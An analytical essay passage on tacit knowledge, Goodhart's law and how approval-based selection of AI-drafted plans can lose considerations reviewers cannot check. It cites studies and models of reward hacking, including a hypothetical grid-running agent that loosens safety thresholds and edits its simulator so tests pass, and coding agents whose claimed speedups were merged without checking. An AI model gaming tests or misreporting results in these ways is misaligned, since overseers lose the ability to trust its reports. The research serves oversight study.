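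Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, started his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". The critical essay *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his example that people can recognise a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how.

Polanyi's remark leaves it unclear whether "cannot" means never or only not yet. For example, Polanyi could explain how cyclists keep their balance, although cyclists themselves can't. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, a cyclist turns towards the lean along a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody learns to ride from this formula, though a robot with fast enough reactions might use it.

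The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates three kinds of tacit knowledge. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unspoken for no deep reason, for example because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the listener needs to hear. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balance. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by taking part in that society. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the first two kinds but cannot spell out the collective kind "as far as we can foresee", although he allows that some genius may prove him wrong.

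Collins gives riding a bicycle in traffic as an example of collective knowledge. In a passage that *New Work on Tacit Knowledge* quotes, he points out that a cyclist relies on unspoken conventions that differ between places and change over time. Another of his examples is a master baker's skill. Machines can take over much of the baker's work, but he thinks they cannot judge how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable.

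Collins developed these ideas by studying British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of laser in the 1970s. Other laboratories already had working models, and written instructions existed, but no scientist succeeded using written sources alone. One difficulty was that a particular wire, the top lead, had to be short. The early builders did not necessarily know this, but those who copied an existing laser copied its short lead too. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew the length mattered, it is odd to call this knowledge at all. The objection is fair, but a planner who redesigned the laser from the written account might still have lengthened the wire, and no reviewer would have known to complain.

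*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) disagrees with Collins about bodily skill. It argues that a skill depends on many variables that continuously affect one another, so nobody could write it down even in principle. If so, no planner could write out what a village nurse notices at the school gate.

Even when people can't describe a skill, they can usually explain why a plan should leave room for it. The health authority's board can review the plan without acquiring the nurse's skill. It needs to know that nurses who regularly see families tend to notice trouble early, that this takes a certain number of hours a week, and that the hours are worth their cost. That fits into two sentences, but the board lacks a good reason to believe them.

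AI systems may also be better than experts at describing what experts do. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave 320 extracts from online maths lessons to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each extract ended with a child's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's reply. The model then wrote out the steps the experts seemed to follow. The researchers compared these steps with a guide that an earlier team had built from interviews with four expert tutors.

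They tested the guides on people who had never tutored maths, and GPT-4o scored their replies from 0 to 10. Without a guide, the novices scored 0.84 points below the experts. With the interview-based guide they scored 0.43 below, and with the AI-written guide they roughly matched the experts.

The advantage of the AI-written guide came mainly from a more caring tone. Novices' replies were not significantly more useful with one guide than with the other, and the study did not measure whether any child learned more. The experts had mentioned encouragement in their interviews, but it ended up as one of ten options in a list, whereas the AI-written guide made it a separate step. This looks like Collins's relational knowledge, which people can state once someone realises that it needs stating. A planner with good records could probably recover much of this kind of knowledge.

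### Claims that a reviewer cannot check

Suppose the planner for the bus network correctly predicts, from years of staff records, that its new timetable will stop experienced drivers from leaving. The transport director can read the prediction in a few seconds, but she can't tell it from an unfounded one, just as the health board couldn't with the claim about the nurses. Better writing doesn't help her, because a skilled writer can make a false claim as persuasive as a true one.

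Her time, training and access to information determine what she can check. She could survey the drivers, or ask what happened when another city adopted similar shifts. She would then know more, but she still couldn't be sure her own drivers would behave the same way.

A reviewer might ask the planner for its reasons, but Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Limits to Legibility* (2022) why this may not be enough. His example is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which chose its moves with two components. One searched through possible continuations of the game, which a person can follow move by move on a board. The other, a neural network, estimated how promising a position was. Kulveit compares this estimate to a feeling. It depended on the combined effect of a huge number of earlier games, so nobody could trace it to a few reasons. AlphaGo could have displayed its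 search, but Kulveit considers the part it couldn't display the most important.

Programmers could easily have made AlphaGo give explanations anyway, by having it find and show a few continuations that agreed with the network's estimate. Every move in them would be legal, and a spectator might well find them convincing. But the program would have picked them to support an estimate the network had already produced, so the spectator would learn little about where the estimate came from.

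Kulveit thinks people often do this too, and he sees several dangers in demanding explicit reasons for everything. People may invent arguments for conclusions they reached in some other way. They may then drop a sound judgement because someone refuted a weak argument that it never depended on. A Go grandmaster who had to play whichever moves he could best justify would become a much weaker player.

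The essay gives an analogy but no data, and Go differs from planning in an important way because a spectator who can't follow AlphaGo's reasons can still watch it win. Kulveit acknowledges that many disagreements can't be settled this way. He compares a newcomer to AI safety to a Go novice who hears two grandmasters disagree about a position and can't make them play it out. The board reading about a clinic merger is in much the same situation.

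He suggests that people who can't explain a judgement should describe the experience behind it and how often similar judgements have proved right. An AI planner that had drawn up hundreds of bus timetables could offer such a record, since passenger numbers are available within months. It would have much less of a record on clinic mergers, which are rare and take years to show their effects.

### Details that take too long to read

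A network of 300 buses that each make 15 trips a day runs 4,500 trips daily. The director could check any one of them, for example to see whether the driver has time for a break. At ten seconds per trip, checking the whole timetable would take her twelve and a half hours, and she would have to start again after every revision.

Nothing in the timetable is hard to explain, and here better writing would help a great deal. The planner could summarise the trips, point out the unusual ones and answer questions. A simple program could also check every driver's break. But the program would check only for problems that someone had thought to specify, and the summary would contain only what the planner selected. Collins remarks that people can make relational knowledge explicit "at least a bit at a time". The director can likewise get any detail she asks for, but she has to know what to ask about.

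### Effects that belong to no single item

Several closures together cause the ambulance problem in the clinic merger, so a description that lists each closure separately can miss it. For example, suppose a district has four ambulances, and each is out on a call 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four are then out about 0.8 percent of the time (0.3⁴). Suppose each closed clinic also raises the 30 percent by four percentage points, because more patients call and the trips are longer.

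After one closure, all four ambulances are out at the same time about 1.3 percent of the time (0.34⁴), an increase of half a percentage point that a board might accept. After five closures, they are all out 6.25 percent of the time (0.5⁴). That is an increase of about 5.4 points, roughly twice what the board would get by multiplying the effect of a single closure by five. Emergencies also cluster on certain nights, so the true figure would probably be higher.

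If the description covers each closure in a separate paragraph, the board will underestimate the danger even if every paragraph is accurate. The planner could fix this by adding that all the ambulances will be out about 6 percent of the time. Systemic effects are often easy to state once someone has calculated them, though the board would still have to trust the calculation.

Some systemic effects, such as the soil decline under the early spruce plantations, have also never been calculated. Better writing cannot supply information the planner lacks, so these effects fall outside the argument about approval, which concerns things the planner knows.

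A planner that wrote better than any human would weaken premise 1 but not refute it. It could at least outline most tacit and systemic considerations, and it could make long material manageable. But the reviewer still could not check many of its statements, and the planner might still be unable to describe some collective knowledge because the conventions keep changing. If the problem is mostly one of checking, better writing by AI systems will not eliminate it, although better tools and evidence for reviewers may reduce it.

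### How much of human judgement written criteria miss

None of this indicates how large the unwritten part is. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured a related quantity, how much of people's judgement of texts escapes written criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements from seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. People had already made these judgements in ordinary life, for example when conference reviewers accepted or rejected papers, editors put stories on a homepage, or readers voted for jokes. The researchers turned the data into 42 tasks in which a model had to predict which texts people favoured.

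They compared three ways of predicting people's choices. The first used only programs that check a text mechanically. For a proposed software change, a program might check whether any test that used to pass now fails. The second added written criteria, such as whether the author explains what changed and why, and a language model applied them to each text. The third, which they call the full model, was a language model they trained directly on the texts and people's choices, so it could pick up patterns that none of the criteria covered.

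To score a model, they took the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen text that people did not favour. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The *articulability gap* is the full model's score minus the score of the model that uses programs and written criteria. To compare tasks, they divided the gap by how far the full model beats guessing:

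share missed by the criteria = (full − criteria) / (full − 0.5)

In predicting votes on short stories on Reddit, the full model scored 0.792, the criteria-based model 0.665, and programs alone 0.609. The full model beats guessing by 0.292 and the criteria-based model by 0.127, so the criteria miss about 43 percent of what the full model can predict.

The averages below cover nineteen of the tasks.

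| Field | Example of a judgement | Average share missed by criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Academic peer review | A conference accepts a paper | 39% |
| Fiction | Readers vote for a story | 39% |
| Humour | Readers vote for a joke | 15% |
| Code | Maintainers accept a change | 14% |
| Comments on US regulations | The agency responds to a comment | 14% |
| Mathematics | Someone accepts an answer to their question | 12% |
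| Press releases | A news outlet covers the release | 11% |

Individual tasks ranged from 8 to 26 percent in mathematics and from 8 to 28 percent in code. Users who choose between mathematical answers respond to more than correctness, although people often treat mathematics and code as fields where a machine can check quality. The low figure for humour surprised the researchers. Programs were poor at predicting which jokes people liked, yet written criteria such as "misdirection" worked well.

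The share also tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, with a correlation of 0.46 across tasks. Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's idea of collective knowledge. If the pattern also holds for plans, a small board's preferences may be easier to write down than those of a large public.

They tried hard to rule out having missed some good criteria. For the Reddit stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimated it would level off at 0.668. Using better language models to apply the criteria, or more complex ways of combining the results, made little difference.

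The full model might also have learned to rely on irrelevant features, such as a text's length or topic. When the researchers removed the influence of these features from its scores on thirteen tasks, it still outperformed the criteria-based model on only three. They consider this test too harsh because it also removes real quality that correlates with an irrelevant feature. For example, a longer story may be better partly because it is longer.

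Even so, the evidence for some fields is weaker than the averages suggest. On paper acceptance, the adjusted full model scored 0.654, below the criteria at 0.668, and the researchers do not treat that gap as established. On the other two peer-review tasks, citations and selection for a conference spotlight, they could not rule out that a longer search for criteria would narrow the gap. They also caution against relying on gaps of about 0.02 or less, which affects some of the mathematics results. The result for Reddit stories is the firmest, since the full model still scored 0.737 after the adjustment.

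The gap affected which texts the models picked. Among stories written for the same prompt, the full model's top choice was one that readers had favoured 73 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the criteria-based model. The full model did better in 13 of 16 such comparisons.

### The test on generated text

In the experiment closest to selection among AI drafts, the researchers generated eighteen candidates for each prompt, using three language models under six sets of instructions, and added human texts written for the same prompt. The criteria-based model and the full model each ranked all the texts. Nobody had voted on the new texts, so the researchers checked where each model's top pick placed in the other model's ranking.

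The paper reports that the criteria-based model ranked the full model's top-ranked text fairly high, but the full model ranked the criteria-based model's top-ranked text somewhat lower. It compares this asymmetry to Goodhart's law, because choosing by written criteria seems to lose some unwritten quality, whereas a text chosen by the full model still does well on the criteria.

For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria-based model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice, about half of it dialogue, with rising tension and a payoff. The full model chose a quiet first-person account with no dialogue. Each ranked the other's choice about tenth out of 22.

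The effect is small, however. The paper's main text puts the two positions at roughly the 70th and 60th percentiles, but the detailed results in its appendix put them at the 71st and 69th. The asymmetry appeared for stories and jokes but went slightly the other way in mathematics. The researchers have not established its cause, which may partly be that the criteria allow only four score levels.

It is also unclear whether the full model had better taste on these texts. In the larger of two sets of story prompts, the criteria-based model ranked a human-written story first in 74 percent of cases, compared with 55 percent for the full model. Readers may not like the human story best, but this result weakens the case for treating the full model as a stand-in for human judgement.

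Spangher and colleagues claim only that the alternative explanations they tested do not account for the gap, not that the gap measures tacit knowledge. Their criteria came from existing collections or from language models, so a rubric that an expert wrote for the purpose might capture more. They ran no reinforcement learning, so they did not test whether training on written criteria would make an AI system's texts lose the qualities those criteria leave out. They also studied creative and professional texts rather than plans.

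### Would whole human judgement lose less than a rubric?

These results suggest an objection to the argument about approval. Human reviewers respond to qualities they cannot state. A transport director who reads a whole plan and decides whether she likes it may therefore preserve considerations that a rubric would miss. If so, the argument applies mainly to rubrics and to AI graders that use them, and developers could avoid much of the loss by training planners on people's overall judgements.

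Medical training offers some support for this. Spangher and colleagues quote a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues in which examiners rated doctors in practical exams, both overall and against checklists. Experienced clinicians did significantly better than trainees on the overall ratings but significantly worse on the checklists. Evidently, expertise that would raise a doctor's overall rating can lower their checklist score.

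But the examiners were watching doctors at work, whereas the director sees only a document about buses. Readers who judge a story are judging the text itself, but a plan description stands for something outside the text. The director can't tell from her unspoken liking for the description whether two drivers will go on waiting for each other.

Two people examined texts that the full model had rated much higher than the criteria-based model did. The shared qualities they found, which the criteria had missed, were mostly clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. A reviewer might well respond to the same qualities in a plan description, and clear writing would at least help her understand it. But a clear and original account of a clinic merger can describe a plan that leaves the nurses no time for the villages. Reviewers who selected plans by overall judgement would then favour well-written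 descriptions, whether or not the plans were good.

The objection is stronger for reviewers with the right experience. Suppose the director spent twenty years as a dispatcher and has seen dozens of timetables succeed or fail. She may feel uneasy about a tight connection without being able to say why, and because her unease comes from that experience, it may be a better guide than any rubric. The members of a health board may have read many merger proposals, but few will have seen what happened in the villages afterwards.

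## How approval of the description changes the plan itself

A consideration that the reviewer can't see may still survive in the plan, just as a builder may insulate a wall that nobody will ever open. Selection removes it only if three other premises hold: the reviewer decides before anyone knows the results (premise 2), approval affects which plans survive (premise 3), and providing for the consideration makes the description look worse (premise 4). Simple models show when these premises produce a loss and roughly how large it would be.

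### Approving a promise

Premise 2 plainly holds for a health board that votes on a merger years before its effects appear. More surprisingly, reviewers often rely on a description even when they could check the result first.

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software. They submit each change as a *pull request*, which contains the new code and a description, and the project's maintainers either merge or reject it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 cases in which agents tried to make software run faster. In one case, an agent reported cutting a calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. Two maintainers looked at the change, and one suggested a stricter test. They merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived, and nobody reported repeating the measurement.

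The researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes. Eighteen delivered what the agent had claimed, three fell short, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on untested inputs. A description can leave out changes like these, although the study doesn't show that merging made them more common.

### Choosing among many drafts

Suppose a plan's value is the sum of L (for legible), the value of what its description conveys, and I (for illegible), the value of what the description leaves out. The planner writes 100 drafts, and a reviewer who judges L perfectly picks the one with the highest L. The effect on I depends on how L and I are correlated across the drafts.

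The calculation is simplest if L and I are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the average I changes steadily as L rises. Let s_L and s_I be their standard deviations, the usual measure of spread, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the winner's L is z standard deviations above average, then on average

change in I = ρ × s_I × z

The best of 100 drafts is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The table compares that draft with one picked at random, when L has a spread of 1 and I has a spread of 3.

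| Correlation between L and I | Change in L | Change in I | Change in the plan's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +2.51 | +3.76 | +6.27 |
| 0 | +2.51 | 0 | +2.51 |
| −0.33 | +2.51 | −2.51 | 0 |
| −0.5 | +2.51 | −3.76 | −1.25 |

With a correlation of −0.5, the reviewer would have done better to pick a draft at random, even though she judged everything in the description correctly. With no correlation, choosing by the description leaves I unchanged on average. The chosen plan is about 2.5 points better than a random one, but a reviewer who could see both parts would have gained about 7.9 points. With a positive correlation, the undescribed part also improves, even though no one reviews it.

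Compared with picking a draft at random, selection changes the plan's worth on average by z × (s_L + ρ × s_I), so it does harm only when the correlation ρ is below −s_L/s_I. A negative correlation is not enough. Because ρ cannot be below −1, the undescribed part must also vary more from draft to draft than the described part.

The effect grows slowly with the number of drafts. In the harmful case, the expected loss is 0.77 points with 10 drafts, 1.25 with 100 and 1.62 with 1,000. If a developer then trains the next planner to write drafts like the winners, and those drafts vary around their new average as widely as before, another round of selection from 100 drafts adds another 1.25 points to the expected loss.

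Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied the general version of this problem, in which someone selects on a score that differs from the goal by some discrepancy. They proved that, when the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal, selecting for higher and higher scores keeps improving the goal as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Here the goal is the plan's total worth, and the discrepancy is the undescribed part with its sign reversed. In the harmful case, the total has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 7 and the undescribed part has a variance of 9, so their guarantee does not apply. They also found that the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero among the highest-scoring options. A reviewer may therefore be right to prefer the top ten drafts to the rest but have little basis for choosing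 between those ten.

A bell curve is a mild assumption because it makes extreme values very rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found that a normally distributed discrepancy weakens the link between measure and goal only slowly. If the discrepancy follows a power law, in which extreme values are much more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case with a heavy-tailed discrepancy in which selecting for the highest scores drives the goal to its lowest possible value. For plans, the danger would come from the occasional draft that saves a lot of money by removing something vital that nobody had listed. A reviewer who sees three drafts will probably never see one like this, but a search through a million may well find one and rank it first.

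### Is the correlation negative in practice?

Nobody seems to have measured how the quality of a plan's described parts correlates with the quality of its undescribed parts, and there are reasons to expect either a positive or a negative correlation. Differences in competence between drafts push it up, since a planner that understands a city's traffic will probably do better on both the described and the undescribed parts of a bus network. But drafts can also divide the same budget differently, and one that spends more on what the description conveys has less for everything else, which pushes the correlation down.

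The experiment by Spangher and colleagues on generated stories suggests a positive correlation, since the stories that did best on written criteria also ranked above average with the model trained on people's choices. But a story has no budget, so a writer can add a twist without taking money away from the dialogue. As planners become more reliable, their drafts may also differ less in competence and more in how they make trade-offs, which would make a negative correlation more likely.

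The calculation also assumes that approval depends on the description. In the pull requests that Qi and colleagues examined, approval depended more on the agent's track record in a project, with which acceptance rose from between 31 and 37 percent to 70 percent. Merged fixes had a larger share of deleted lines among the lines changed, but the researchers detected no other difference between merged and rejected fixes in the content, descriptions, tests or measurements they had coded. If maintainers mostly go by track record, their approvals have little influence on what a fix contains.

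If the reviewer's score has a correlation of only 0.3 with L and the rest is noise, all the changes in the table shrink to 30 percent of their size, and the loss in the harmful case falls from 1.25 points to about 0.38. Careless review therefore reduces both the benefit and the harm of selection. An AI grader that applies a rubric consistently would increase both by removing much of this noise.

### Dividing a fixed budget

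The selection model takes the correlation as given. A negative correlation could come from a limited budget, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out what happens when an optimiser exploits it fully.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so nobody can have as much as they want of everything. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy. They proved that if this process settles down, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the process could not have settled, because the robot could reduce that attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase one in the proxy, and score higher.

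The robot only has to be able to convert the missing attributes into something that counts. It doesn't need a preference against them, or even any information about them.

Reaching the minimum is not always bad. The paper points out that it may even be the best result available, for example if the missing attributes matter very little. A second theorem therefore gives conditions under which the person ends up worse off than any level she could name. The two main conditions are that changing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage. The first is typically true when each attribute matters less the more of it there is.

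The paper's example is a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so an even balance gives 5 of each, or 20 in total. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because these are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of these two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In the paper's simulation, total value rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The same happened with every other pair of attributes tested.

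A smaller calculation shows why the damage comes late. Suppose a transport department has 10 million euros to divide between running buses more often, which appears in the plan description, and having experienced drivers ride along with new ones, whose benefit reviewers can't check. The benefit of each is the square root of the millions spent on it, so the first million does more good than the tenth. An even split is worth √5 + √5, or 4.47. Spending everything on frequency is worth √10, or 3.16, which is 29 percent less.

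Most of this loss comes from moving the last million to frequency. A nine-to-one split is still worth 4.00. Moving the last million raises the described value only from 3.00 to 3.16, but it cuts the undescribed value from 1 to 0. A reviewer who compares a few drafts may overlook a gain of 0.16, but an optimiser that searches thoroughly would take it.

Economists knew about this problem long before developers trained AI systems on approval. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores. These teachers have a reason to spend more time on the skills the tests measure and less on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

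Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a home contractor gives a stronger result. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, and the job is worthless to her unless he provides some of these. The contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides his attention. A bonus for punctuality, however small, gives him a reason to put all his attention on punctuality. They proved that the homeowner does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, even though punctuality is valuable and measurable.

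That result depends on attention being fully interchangeable between the tasks. If doing one task makes the other easier, rewarding the measurable one can help both. For example, teaching pupils to read fluently may make it easier to teach them to argue. If so, giving the teacher a bonus for reading scores would also help the pupils argue somewhat better.

Firms seem to behave as the model predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employ their own sales staff while others use independent agents on commission. The best predictor of having in-house staff was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Companies apparently avoid strong rewards where they can see only part of the work.

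A teacher runs out of hours, whereas an AI planner with more computing power can consider both the bus timetable and the new drivers at length. The planner's limit is money, because the city still has only 10 million euros. A more capable planner may find cheaper ways to provide both goods, but as long as money is short, anything it spends on the ride-alongs could have gone toward raising its score.

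### A planner that partly cares about the real goal

The robot and the contractor with a bonus both put nothing into what nobody measures. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapted the economists' model to AI systems and allowed for partial neglect. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score, as opposed to the real goal, drives the system's behaviour. A described quality gets weight from both, but an undescribed one gets only its weight from the goal, multiplied by 1 − λ.

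They proved that, for any λ above zero, such a system puts too little effort into the undescribed qualities. They present this as inevitable for any optimised AI agent. But the proof establishes only the direction of the error, not its size, which matters more for the argument about plans.

In the transport budget example, the size of the loss depends on λ. If λ is 0.5, the best split by the planner's mixed standard is 8 million euros for frequency and 2 million for the ride-alongs. This plan is worth 4.24, only 5 percent below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, the ride-alongs get about 100,000 euros and the plan is worth 3.46. A planner that gives substantial weight to the goal could therefore make the predicted mistake every time and lose very little. Premise 5 concerns whether training leaves the planner with that weight.

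Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as AI agents use more tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs, and 100 tools in 4,950, so there are soon more things that could go wrong than anyone could realistically check. The same arithmetic applies to systemic considerations in a plan with many parts, although many of the pairs will not matter.

They reject the idea that one overall score for the whole result could solve this, because a single number carries too little information. This is unconvincing, since the real goal in their own model is also a single number, and a score that tracked it closely would be enough. The difficulty is that a reviewer cannot produce such a score for effects she cannot check.

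### Rejecting what is hard to judge

So far we have assumed that the reviewer judges everything in the description correctly and without effort. But a good, clearly written plan may differ so much from what exists that she can't tell whether to trust it.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, modelled an AI assistant that proposes changes to a design and a user who accepts or rejects each one. The user compares the gain from the change with a penalty for the effort of evaluating it. The penalty grows with the distance between the proposal and the present state. In their formula,

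probability of acceptance = 1/(1 + e^−k(gain − penalty))

where k describes how sharply the user responds to the difference. Acceptance is more likely than rejection only if the gain exceeds the penalty.

In their illustration, k is 1, the gain equals the distance, and the penalty is half the distance squared. The last column below shows the gain times the chance of acceptance, which is the average benefit of making that proposal once.

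| Distance from the present state | Gain | Penalty | Chance of acceptance | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% | 0.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% | 0.07 |

Beyond a distance of 2, rejection is more likely than acceptance, even though every further step would make the user better off. If developers trained a planner only to maximise its approval rate, it would choose a distance of 1. A planner that maximised the average benefit would choose a distance of 2 and have half its plans rejected.

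Rejected proposals also help the assistant learn how much the user can evaluate. Zhu and colleagues proved that in this model the most informative proposals are always more likely to be rejected than accepted. In the illustration, these proposals are at a distance of about 3, where the user rejects more than four in five. A planner that avoids rejection would rarely learn that a particular reviewer could have evaluated a bolder plan.

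They tested several assistants on simulated users. In one task, the user wanted to reach the end of one of four branches. The assistant did not know which branch and could make only five proposals. When distant proposals were hard to evaluate, an assistant that always proposed the most valuable position never succeeded. An assistant that allowed for the user's limits, learned from each answer and looked ahead succeeded in 51.5 percent of runs, compared with 21.5 percent for one that learned about the user but did not look ahead. With full knowledge of the user, the success rate was 99 percent. When distant proposals were easier to evaluate, looking ahead brought no advantage.

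These users behaved exactly as the formula prescribed, so the results cannot show that people respond this way. They do show that adapting a plan to its reviewer can help her, since a series of modest steps may get her further than a brilliant redesign that she turns down.

The effect on plans depends on where the missing considerations are. Fixing a systemic problem often means changing many things at once. If buses run late because of how the whole timetable fits together, a planner may have to redraw dozens of routes, and the director may reject the new timetable because she can't follow it. She may then approve small repairs that leave the cause in place.

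Tacit considerations may fare better. A plan that changes little in the present network will probably preserve the arrangement between the two bus drivers who informally wait for each other. Caution about radical plans can therefore protect local practices that no description mentions, including from the losses that the selection and budget models predict. Removing this caution, for example by giving reviewers better tools for understanding such plans, would also remove some of that protection.

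### Large changes by coding agents

Pull requests offer a rough check on whether reviewers reject work that is hard to judge. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents, of which maintainers merged about 71 percent. The unmerged requests tended to be slightly larger. In a randomly drawn pair of one unmerged and one merged request, the unmerged one changes more lines of code about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

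One maintainer explained a rejection in the model's terms: "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) also lists size among the common reasons for rejecting agents' work. But size was rarely the recorded reason in the 600 rejections that Ehsani and colleagues read. In 228 of them, the most common pattern, no person had meaningfully engaged with the pull request. Larger changes can also go wrong in more places, so maintainers may reject some of them for good reasons unrelated to the effort of reading.

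There is no clear sign that agents have learned to keep their changes small. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) treats size as an established influence on whether people accept a change, but reports that studies disagree about whether agents' changes are larger or smaller than human programmers'. Qi and colleagues found that 46 percent of agents' performance fixes revised a group of related files together, compared with 27 percent in an earlier study of human fixes. The comparison is loose because the two sets of projects differ, but it does not suggest that approval has led agents to make smaller changes.

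### When the pressure is absent

Under some conditions in the models, approval would not drive out qualities that the description omits. One condition, as in the clinic case, is that keeping such a quality does not make the plan look worse to reviewers. This happens more often than the budget model implies, because many rubrics stop giving credit above a certain level. For example, if a bus plan already puts nine in ten households near a stop, adding more stops earns no further credit.

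Suppose the transport department's plan meets every criterion after spending 6 million euros, and the rubric gives no credit for saving money. The planner can then spend the other 4 million on ride-alongs without lowering its score. The resulting plan is worth √6 + √4, or 4.45, almost as much as the even split. But the score gives the planner no reason to spend the money this way, and if the reviewer also rewards low cost, spending on ride-alongs lowers the score again.

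The pressure also disappears when an undescribed quality improves along with described ones. Careful maintenance makes buses punctual, which the description reports, and spares drivers the stress of breakdowns, which it leaves out. Wang and Huang accept that unmeasured qualities can benefit this way, and that this reduces the distortion. But the connection has to hold under selection. Among ordinary drafts, the punctual networks may well be the well-maintained ones, but a planner under strong pressure might find an easier way to look punctual, such as adding spare minutes to every timetable.

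Later outcomes can reward the quality as well. In an extension of their model, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person watch the world change and replace the proxy at regular intervals. She keeps gaining until the attributes matter about equally to her, provided that each new proxy contains the attributes she cares about most at that moment, the robot does not waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for her to react. In the transport example, the director could move money back before the ride-alongs disappeared if she noticed that new drivers were struggling and traced their difficulties to the missing money.

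Rewarding outcomes with a fixed measure also has dangers. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns rewards for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The number of outages is a real outcome, but also a very short description of the grid's state.

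They proved that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed measure of this kind will bring about worse results than acting at random would. One severe condition of their main theorem is that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They treated this as a limitation and extended the result to groups of similar outcomes. They also showed that an agent under limited optimisation pressure can do better than one that acts at random, and suggested updating the measure continually as people see its effects.

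Developers who want to train planners on outcomes therefore need results soon enough to correct the measure. Such results are far easier to get from bus networks than from clinic mergers.

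## Why a planner that knows may still leave things out

In the transport budget example, a planner that gave half its weight to the city's real goal lost only 5 percent of the plan's value. A capable AI planner may know more about the city than the director does, but under Premise 5, knowledge alone is not enough to make it protect what she cannot see.

A planner represents a consideration when its internal state contains the relevant information, whether or not the planner acts on it. For example, a satnav can store the location of every school in a city and still send traffic past them at nine in the morning because it ranks routes only by travel time.

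Information affects a plan through the criterion the planner uses to rank its options. If training has led the planner to rank drafts by their chance of approval, knowing that two bus drivers wait for each other matters only where it helps predict the director's reaction. A planner might have better motives, and models of informed advisers show how much difference the motive makes.

### An adviser who wants the best project

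Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, studied an adviser who shares almost all the aims of the person deciding. In their numerical example, applied here to the bus network, the director can build an express line, adopt a new timetable or keep the present network. The express line is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The timetable is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, independently of the line.

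The planner knows both values. The director knows only the odds and can't check what the planner tells her. If she adopts a reform, she and the planner both get its full value. Suppose their only conflict of interest is that keeping the present network is worth 5.2 to her, because it saves money, but nothing to the planner.

If the planner always recommends the better reform, it recommends the express line only when the line is worth 7, so the director accepts that recommendation. When it recommends the timetable, she can infer that the line is worth 1, but the timetable could still be worth 4 or 6. Its average value of 5 is less than 5.2, so she keeps the present network.

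Che and colleagues call the express line *conditionally better-looking* than the timetable. This means that the reviewer would expect more from the line if an honest adviser ranked it first than from the timetable if the adviser ranked that first. Here those expectations are 7 for the line and 5 for the timetable. Without advice, the timetable looks better, because it is worth 5 on average and the line is worth 4.

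An honest planner would get nothing half the time. It can do better by sometimes recommending the line when the line is worth 1 and the timetable is worth 4. This makes its recommendations of the timetable more convincing, because a larger share of them come from cases where the timetable is worth 6.

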